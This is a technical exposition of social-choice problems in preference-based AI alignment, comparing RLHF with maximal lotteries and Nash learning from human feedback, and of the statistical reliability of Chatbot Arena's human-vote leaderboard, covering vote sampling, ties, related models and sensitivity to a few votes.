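| First group | 31.6% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Second group | 68.4% | 0 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.316 | 0.068 | 50% |

The votes split evenly, although X's average utility is 4.6 times Y's. If the labels X and Y were swapped, the votes would still split evenly, so no number of votes can show which response is better.

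This happens because choice probabilities level off as the utility gap grows, as with the averaged weights earlier. The first group's gap is ten times the second's, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split. If the probability rose in a straight line with the gap, the vote share would determine the average gap exactly. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other curve, one can construct two populations with the same votes but different average utilities.

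### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, which was used earlier for elections. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable utility to the utility delivered. They allow unlimited comparisons, so the ratio doesn't reflect a shortage of data.

Their lower bound uses a larger version of the example. There are many responses, and the first group values only X. The second group values every response except X, all by the same small amount. With suitable group sizes every pair splits 50–50, so any rule that sees one comparison per annotator can find X only by luck. As the number of responses grows and the second group's utilities shrink, the ratio approaches

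D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10, and it is close to η/2 for large η. It grows without bound in the limit where annotators always give the same answer to the same comparison, which is consistent with the earlier negative results for elections.

| Method | Free to choose any policy | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
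| Any method, one comparison per annotator | at least D(η) | at least D(η) |
| RLHF | at least about η for large η, at most D(η)² | can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D(η) | D(η) |

When RLHF doesn't have to stay close to the reference policy, it chooses the Borda winner. At η = 10, its worst case is at most 25, compared with 5 for the best possible rule.

The requirement to stay close can make RLHF much worse. Developers measure the distance between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes large when the new policy often gives responses that the original hardly ever gave. Gölz and colleagues construct a case like the following, again with η = 10:

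| | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Nearly everyone prefers Z to the other two. But Y beats Z in 0.10% of comparisons, because a few people strongly prefer it, while X beats Z in only 0.06%. If Z appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as X or Y, these rare wins outweigh X's 73% win rate against Y, and the fitted reward ranks Y above X.

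This mistake is harmless if training can move the model to Z, which has the highest score and is also the best response. But suppose the original model gives X and Y half the time each and almost never gives Z. A limit on the KL divergence can then allow any mix of X and Y but prevent Z from becoming common. RLHF then moves the model to Y, which has a hundredth of X's average utility. Gölz and colleagues also show that if developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, no function of η bounds the loss.

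### Whether the data match the model

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF by tracing the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the original model gives. The two papers, which share Haghtalab as an author, have compatible results because Gölz and colleagues' exponential example needs the mismatch, and they left open what happens without it.

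The reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, studies RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency under the original model. For what Oko and colleagues call a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of the order of ηB, up to logarithmic factors. Because B is a logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of only about 7. When the data and the original model have the same distribution of responses, the distortion is of the order of η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that users' diversity alone does not usually make RLHF break down.

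Which result applies therefore depends on where the comparisons come from. A developer who samples both responses from the model about to be trained should be close to the matched case, while one who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses may be far from it. Even in the matched case, a policy "within a constant factor" of the optimum could still fall well short of it.

### Maximal lotteries

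RLHF went wrong in the example because one score per response couldn't match all three win rates, and the fit was poor for the pair that rarely appeared. An alternative is to choose responses directly from the pairwise majorities, without scores.

A maximal lottery can be defined through a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer her response minus the share who prefer her opponent's. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's payoff is the negative of hers. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing a response at random that has an expected payoff of at least zero whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea as a voting rule, and Peter Fishburn developed it.

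In the three-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the first player names responses A, B and C, respectively.

- If the opponent always names C, the first player's expected payoff is (b − a)/3, so a can't exceed b.
- If the opponent always names A, it is (c − b)/3, so b can't exceed c.
- If the opponent always names B, it is (a − c)/3, so c can't exceed a.

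All three probabilities must therefore equal one third.

When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, so do the probabilities. Among the earlier eleven voters, A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 7/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 3/11 for C. B is the Borda winner but gets the lowest probability.

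In the running example, A beats both B and C by 3–2. Any lottery that gives B or C a positive probability has a negative expected payoff against an opponent who always names A, so the only maximal lottery chooses A with certainty. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

Removing a response that has no chance of being chosen leaves the lottery unchanged, so C can't act as a spoiler here as it does under Borda's rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a proof that, in a version of Arrow's framework that allows lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies his main conditions. Adding an exact copy of a response also leaves the other responses' chances unchanged, but adding a near-copy can change them, as Halpern and colleagues note. Suppose A and B tie, and someone adds a slightly improved wording of A that wins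 over one more annotator. The new wording narrowly beats both A and B, so the lottery now always chooses it.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can give far too many possible responses for anyone to solve this game directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, approaches the solution by training:

1. Developers fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer the first.
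2. The language model answers a prompt, and so does an opponent, typically derived from earlier versions of the same model.
3. Training makes responses that the preference model expects to beat the opponent's more likely, subject to a penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. The opponent is updated, and the process repeats.

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats on average. For a single prompt without the penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. When the penalty applies to both players, the equilibrium is unique.

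The equilibrium has the lowest possible distortion because it does well against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues' proof needs one fact about the logistic curve. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and it flattens as the gap grows. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

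σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓv).

If u ≥ v, the left side is at most η(u − v)/4, and the inequality follows because ℓ ≤ 1/4. If u < v, the curve is at least ηℓ(v − u) below one half, so the inequality also holds.

Let u be an annotator's utility from a response by the equilibrium policy, and v her utility from a response by the best allowed policy. Averaged over annotators and responses, the left side is the equilibrium policy's win rate against the best allowed policy minus one half, which can't be negative. A quarter of the equilibrium policy's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the best allowed policy's. This means the best allowed policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(η) times the equilibrium policy's.

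This argument works for any original model, any limit on the KL divergence and any way of sampling pairs, provided every pair has some chance of appearing. A Borda winner is guaranteed only to win at least half its comparisons against the average opponent in the data. The proof for Borda's rule has to use the inequality twice, so its upper bound is D(η)².

*Jackpot!* also tested the two methods in controlled experiments, including one that used the five rankings from the running example. In that experiment, the model trained with RLHF came to favour the Borda winner, B, while the method that imitates a maximal lottery favoured the majority's choice, A. The paper reports that results also matched theory when preferences formed a cycle and when an irrelevant response was added. Because the experimenters chose the preferences, these results show that training can reach the predicted winners,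 but not how often the two methods would differ on real feedback.

### How often majorities cycle

When there is a Condorcet winner, an ordinary reward model fitted to majority labels can also rank it first. A lottery is most useful when there is no such winner.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with every pairwise majority if and only if the majorities don't form a cycle. In simulations with three responses, they found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. The earlier figure of 9% is higher because it is based on many annotators each drawing a ranking at random, which keeps the population close to evenly split among the rankings.

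The probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as n grows. Suppose there are three annotators and every ranking is equally likely. Any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18, and groups of three that share no responses do so independently. A hundred responses contain 33 such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 85%. With 300 responses, it is above 99%.

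A Condorcet winner can exist despite a cycle, but winners also become rare as the number of alternatives n grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and with many annotators it falls almost as fast as 1/n.

Liu and colleagues extend these results to annotators who favour some responses over others. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that each response's strength lies within a fixed range that doesn't depend on the number of responses.

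This assumption limits what the theorem shows about real disagreement. In such a population, the share who prefer one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so if the strengths differ, the whole population's majorities contain no cycle and a reward model can represent them perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel's votes differ from the population's by chance. Asking more annotators about the same responses would eventually remove these cycles. Cycles would persist only if groups had systematically different rankings, as in the three-voter example, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such groups are.

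Observed cycles don't settle the question either:

- Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but one documented case gives no rate.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a language-model exam. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length. A subject counted if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the search was likely to find one.
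- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four test sets of 216 to 363 cycles from rated responses by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, such as honesty for A against B and helpfulness for B against C.
- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found cycles in a language model's own repeated choices, and explained them as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

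None of these works measures how often the majority preferences of human annotators form cycles. If cycles are rare, developers could get most of the benefit from majority labels, at least where they can collect several votes per pair.

### Randomness, minorities and training

A policy that follows a maximal lottery may give different answers when the same question is repeated. This is harmless, and perhaps welcome, for a poem or a restaurant recommendation. But if annotators' majority preferences form a cycle on a question about drug doses, finding out who is right would be better than answering at random.

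Liu and colleagues regard mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since RLHF without its penalty tends to collapse to a single response. But the lottery can choose a minority favourite only when the majorities cycle, and even then its probability depends on the margins of other contests. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the lottery always gives that response. In the running example, it never gives B, which two annotators rank first.

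The lottery can also override a minority that has much more at stake. In the running example, suppose the three annotators who rank A first value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. Everyone values C well below B. B's average utility is 0.94 and A's is 0.6. At η = 5, the three choose B over A 38% of the time, so B wins 62% of all comparisons with A, and Nash learning without a penalty chooses B. At η = 50, the three almost always choose A, so A wins 60% of the comparisons and Nash learning chooses A.

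Gölz and colleagues' guarantee therefore depends on annotators choosing less consistently when they care little about the answer. Someone who clicks carelessly because she is tired would seem to care little and would lose influence, even if the answer matters a lot to her. The theorem also assumes that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that η is the same for everyone.

An average over all users can hide large losses for some of them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that Nash learning's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. Their method lets the policy depend on which known, possibly overlapping groups a user belongs to. With enough comparisons, every group's average utility is within a factor D(η) of what the best single lottery for that group would give. Each user supplies only one comparison,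 but small groups require more comparisons in total. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used separate ratings to measure utility. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. Even Nash learning's loss was modest, but four coffees are a much easier case than open-ended text. Their method requires developers to know the relevant groups in advance and observe who belongs to them.

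Training towards an equilibrium is harder than training towards a fixed score. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that learns only to beat its latest version could switch from always giving A to always giving C, then B, then A again, forever. Penalties and opponents that combine several earlier versions can make training more stable, but developers still have to generate and judge opponents' answers throughout. The theorem describes only the equilibrium, so it guarantees nothing about a training run that stops before reaching it.

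### A second comparison from each annotator

A policy could aim for something other than the highest average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is also higher for the first response. With two users, it is 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

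If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong supporters of each. The same problem arises with rankings, as the first section's example of opposite rankings showed. A population split evenly between the ranking A, B, C and its reverse produces the same 50–50 vote on every pair as one split evenly between B, A, C and its reverse.

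If each annotator compares A with both B and C, everyone in the first population prefers A to both alternatives or to neither, while everyone in the second prefers A to exactly one. A developer who wants to avoid giving anyone their last choice would therefore pick B in the first case and A in the second. To distinguish the two cases, the developer needs a record of which answers came from the same person.

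Halpern and colleagues report a more general result for annotators who weight a response's features differently. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator identify the whole distribution of weights, so developers could optimise average utility, Nash welfare or any other measure that depends on it. Asking each annotator to choose the best of three responses gives similarly complete information under suitable assumptions. These results assume unlimited data, and estimating the distribution from finite data may take a great many annotators.

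A second comparison from each annotator can also help with average utility. In the earlier example, 31.6% of annotators value only X. Suppose the others value every other response at 0.1. Annotators still split 50–50 on each pair. But if a person's errors are independent, X wins both of its comparisons with two other responses for 37% of annotators, while any other response wins both of its comparisons for only 25%. A rule that used these patterns could identify X.

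Borda's rule and maximal lotteries don't detect them, because both rules use only the vote shares for each pair. Gölz and colleagues also show that, after a slight change to the example, X narrowly loses every head-to-head contest but is still far better on average. Any rule that gives such a loser no more than an equal share of the probability has a distortion of at least D(η), however many comparisons each annotator makes. To do better, a rule must sometimes favour a response that a majority rejects in every comparison.

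## Leaderboards of language models built from human votes

Chatbot Arena, the most influential public ranking of language models by human votes, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group that created it, announced the ranking's move to a separate website in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The project later became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

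### From a vote to a rank

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the site's original design, in which visitors voted before learning which two models they were comparing. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that the site chose pairs adaptively, favouring those whose votes would most reduce the uncertainty in the scores.

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically all have the same chance of appearing, though Arena makes some adjustments. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example. Companies can also enter unreleased models, but at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

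Before fitting the scores, Arena discards votes from users whose voting looks arbitrary, votes from conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and most votes on repeats of very common prompts, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Removing these repeats alone eliminates about 10% of votes.

The fit is a Bradley–Terry model with weights. It chooses the scores that maximise

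Σ (1/Pᵢⱼ) · log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all votes in which model i beat model j, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of showing that pair. The weights stop frequently shown pairs from counting for more. In the running example, A overtook B when voters compared those two ten times as often as the other pairs, and these weights would put B back on top. With equal weight on every pair, the order is Borda's. Arena introduced an improved version of the weights in July 2025 and claims that scores stay unbiased however it samples. The claim is reasonable as far as sampling goes, but under Borda's rule the order of two models still depends on which others are in the fit.

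Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. This moves models' scores closer together. For example, a model that wins 36 of 100 votes, loses 24 and ties 40 has a share of 56%, compared with 60% if the ties are left out.

Visitors may also favour long or heavily formatted answers whatever their content. The open-source code that LMArena released for its rankings can correct for this by modelling the log-odds as

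sᵢ − sⱼ + β · (zᵢ − zⱼ),

where z measures an answer's length and formatting, and the fit estimates β along with the scores. A model's score then reflects how it would do against answers in the same style. This is useful if visitors reward padding, but it also takes credit away from answers that are longer because they are more complete. Arena stopped using the correction for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there.

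Similar terms correct for two biases in a newer source of votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles. Visitors in these battles favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they were already using.

Arena publishes a confidence interval for each model's score. Scores are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 10-point lead means a 51.4% win rate. After 1,000 votes without ties against evenly matched opponents, a model's margin of error is about ±22 points. Arena also converts the intervals into a "rank spread", which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

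| Model | Score | Interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1450 | 1446–1454 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1444 | 1440–1448 | 2 | 1–3 |
| R | 1438 | 1434–1442 | 3 | 2–3 |

LMArena used to publish only each model's best possible rank, which made new models with few votes and wide intervals look better than they should have. It now describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition P and R are tied, even though P's whole interval is above R's. The intervals are therefore the better guide for comparing two particular models. They measure only the error from a limited number of votes, and would be just as narrow if the Bradley–Terry model were wrong.

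### Testing one score per model

If one model beats a second at odds of 2 to 1, and the second beats a third at 3 to 1, then giving each model a single score implies that the first beats the third at 6 to 1. In a November 2026 preprint, Bakshi and colleagues tested whether odds multiply in this way, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024.

Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes without a tie. Their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. To see whether this was typical of related models, the researchers gave each kind of pair a multiplier k and fitted

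log-odds that i beats j = k · (sᵢ − sⱼ),

with k = 1 for unrelated models. A multiplier of 1.37 means that votes are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores imply, which turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, or 70% into 76%.

| Relation between the models | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, ties left out | k, ties as half wins | k in 2025 data, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
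| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Same lab, different generations | 119 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

The headline figure of 1.37 leaves out ties. It falls to 1.19 under Arena's own rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each model. Voters call a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models, and the extra ties bring the results between versions closer to even. When voters do prefer one version, they agree more about which is better than they do for unrelated models.

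The 2025 data contain 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. All three multipliers are again above 1, but there are too few data to be sure of any one of them. For example, the interval for versions of one model runs from 0.97 to 2.37. Together, the three are hard to explain by chance (p = 0.004 with a slightly lower minimum number of votes per pair).

The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classical reason in 1960, with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them compares the few details that differ, so the better recording usually wins. The choice between either recording and a different kind of music depends more on taste, so the votes are closer to even.

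Thurstone's model can express this if the errors in a voter's impressions are correlated. Two versions of a chatbot may share a chatty tone that a voter dislikes. Her dislike lowers her impression of both and cancels out when she compares them, which leaves less noise to hide the real difference. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, and unrelated models have uncorrelated errors, then

k = 1/√(1 − ρ),

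so a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Similarity between the answers did predict more decisive votes, and similar wording or formatting mattered more than similar meaning.

Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. If some voters love one lab's style and others hate it, the pooled votes between that lab's models and its rivals' models will be close to even, while votes between the lab's own models will not be affected. Bakshi and colleagues say Arena's data isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from correlated impressions.

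Luce's axiom requires the product rule and also requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Arena never shows three answers at once, so the researchers tested the axiom with four language models as judges. In a set of three answers, replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the other two raised the odds of choosing the uncopied answer over the copied one by about 10%. The near-copy had taken votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the blue bus takes passengers mostly from the red one.

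But within individual prompts, the average rise was only 3% and might have been zero. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so the pooled choices can shift even if the axiom holds for each prompt. Arena's votes therefore provide stronger evidence against the product rule than against Luce's axiom.

Correcting for related models hardly changes the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 data, the corrected and original orders had a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no model moved more than three places or 8 points. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so related models have little influence on each other's scores.

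The error matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because the scores imply log-odds about 9% too close to zero. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated that win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points however many there were. Direct votes become more accurate after about 375, since their error falls in proportion to the square root of their number.

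### How few votes can change the top

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed Chatbot Arena's top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming projects.

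Such upsets have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit, because each loss lowers a model's score in proportion to its predicted chance of winning. A loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended this work to reversing or adding votes. They estimated each vote's influence from the slope of the fit, changed the most influential votes first, and then refitted the scores. The table gives the number of changes they needed in a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Their search finds a set of votes that works, but a smaller set may exist.

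| Change | New top model | 23rd model overtakes 22nd | Same, with separate confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove votes | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Reverse votes | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Add votes with chosen winners | 9 | 2 | 26 |

A tiny change is bound to swap two models that are almost tied, so these numbers are alarming only if one relies on a single place in the ranking. Readers should already know from the confidence intervals that such close placings are uncertain. Random changes barely affected the order. Even 30 reversals chosen to disturb the whole ranking lowered its Kendall's tau correlation with the original only to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places.

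Deliberate manipulation is a more serious worry, because confidence intervals account only for random errors. An attacker could recognise the anonymous models from their answers and add votes, though they couldn't delete other people's. Manipulating a larger and more carefully filtered leaderboard would presumably take more than 26 votes.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its votes, which were 6.2% of the total, 28 other models changed rank and one moved ten places. Arena limits this problem by keeping a retired model's votes in the fit after it takes the model off the list.

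### Private tests and uneven sampling

In 2025 Singh and colleagues published a critique of Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues summarise it as arguing that companies could distort the rankings by testing models privately and disclosing results selectively, that Arena shared data unevenly, and that its decisions to include or drop models affected the rankings.

Selective disclosure inflates scores even if nobody cheats. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. A company that can test only one variant doesn't get this increase.

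LMArena's operators defend private testing, calling it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. The current policy still lets companies test several variants, but since September 2025 Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its public release. The new votes remove the 15 points gained by luck if they replace the old ones.

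They don't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ, or of seeing what visitors ask. Arena shares conversations from private tests with the companies whose models were tested, and those companies can train their models on them. If this makes the models please Arena's visitors more, those visitors do benefit, as LMArena says, but a higher score becomes weaker evidence that a model will also suit people who never use the site.

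Arena reweights the votes to correct for uneven sampling. This stops the sampling rates from biasing the scores, but it can't add missing information, so models with few votes still have wide intervals. Arena acknowledges that the reweighting made intervals wider and produced more ties.

### Users who want different models

Suppose 60% of users rank six models from 1 to 6, best first, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Votes on every pair split 60–40, and a Bradley–Terry leaderboard lists the models from 1 to 6. If users try only the top three, 40% of them see only their three least favourite models.

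Haghtalab and colleagues use this example to argue for a condition called local stability. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The idea is that if users share k places, a group of more than 1/k of them who agree on a model is large enough to claim one place.

In the example, 40% of users prefer model 6 to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of 33%. The excess is larger for the top five, because the limit is only 20%. Moving model 6 to second place solves the problem, since the top two then include each user's favourite.

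Pairwise vote shares can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population in which every pair also splits 60–40, but everyone's favourite is model 1, 2 or 3. The original order serves these users well. Telling the two populations apart takes more than one comparison from each person, as with the opposite rankings in the first section.

Their method chooses k models in rounds:

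1. Take the users whom the models chosen so far don't represent well, and find a lottery over small groups of models that is close to stable for them.
2. From the groups in that lottery, choose the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. Roughly, a user is satisfied if her favourite in the chosen group is at least as good as her favourite in a randomly drawn group at least a quarter of the time.
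3. Add the chosen models to the list, and repeat with the remaining users and a group about half as large.

For a top eight, the groups have about four, two, one and one models. The researchers then repeat this method to build a full ranking.

The guarantee for a single group of k models is that, with high probability, at most a fraction of about 16/k of users prefer an excluded model to every model in the group. For a top ten, this rules nothing out, because 16/10 is greater than 1. For a top 32, it still allows half of users to prefer an excluded model to all 32. The guarantee for full rankings is weaker by a further constant factor.

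Haghtalab and colleagues ran experiments on populations constructed partly from Arena data. The Bradley–Terry order sometimes violated local stability, while their method did much better than its guarantee. Violations can therefore occur with realistic vote shares. The experiments don't show how many of Arena's actual visitors the current order serves badly, because the researchers had to fill in preferences that single votes don't reveal.

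The method would also require a different kind of voting, in which each user answers consistently across a number of comparisons that grows roughly in proportion to k. Someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about history counts as two types of user, so each user's comparisons would have to be about the same kind of task.

### Which uses the votes support

Arena's broad order is a fairly secure summary of what its visitors prefer on the questions they ask, because few plausible corrections or small changes to the votes move a model far. The order may not carry over to other judges and questions. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge 22 models on 750 prompts, comparing each with a fixed reference model. The average correlation with Arena's order was 0.48, so about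 a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order. Errors by the AI judge could explain part of this disagreement.

Ranking two models of similar strength takes far more votes than a model has when it first appears on the list. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate, a lead of about 35 points, takes 617 direct comparisons without ties, with a 20% chance of missing it. By the same formula, a lead of 10 points takes about 7,500. Indirect comparisons help, but for two versions of the same model they make the difference look smaller than it is. A company deciding whether to replace an old version should therefore compare the two directly.

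A single overall ranking can't predict what a particular group wants, because very different populations can produce the same votes. Arena's separate leaderboards for coding, expert questions and various occupations are more relevant, but they have fewer votes. Expert questions make up 5.5% of prompts, so if they receive the same share of votes, a model's margin of error would be about four times as wide as on the overall leaderboard. These leaderboards also sort votes by question, so they still group together two lawyers who ask the same thing but want different answers.
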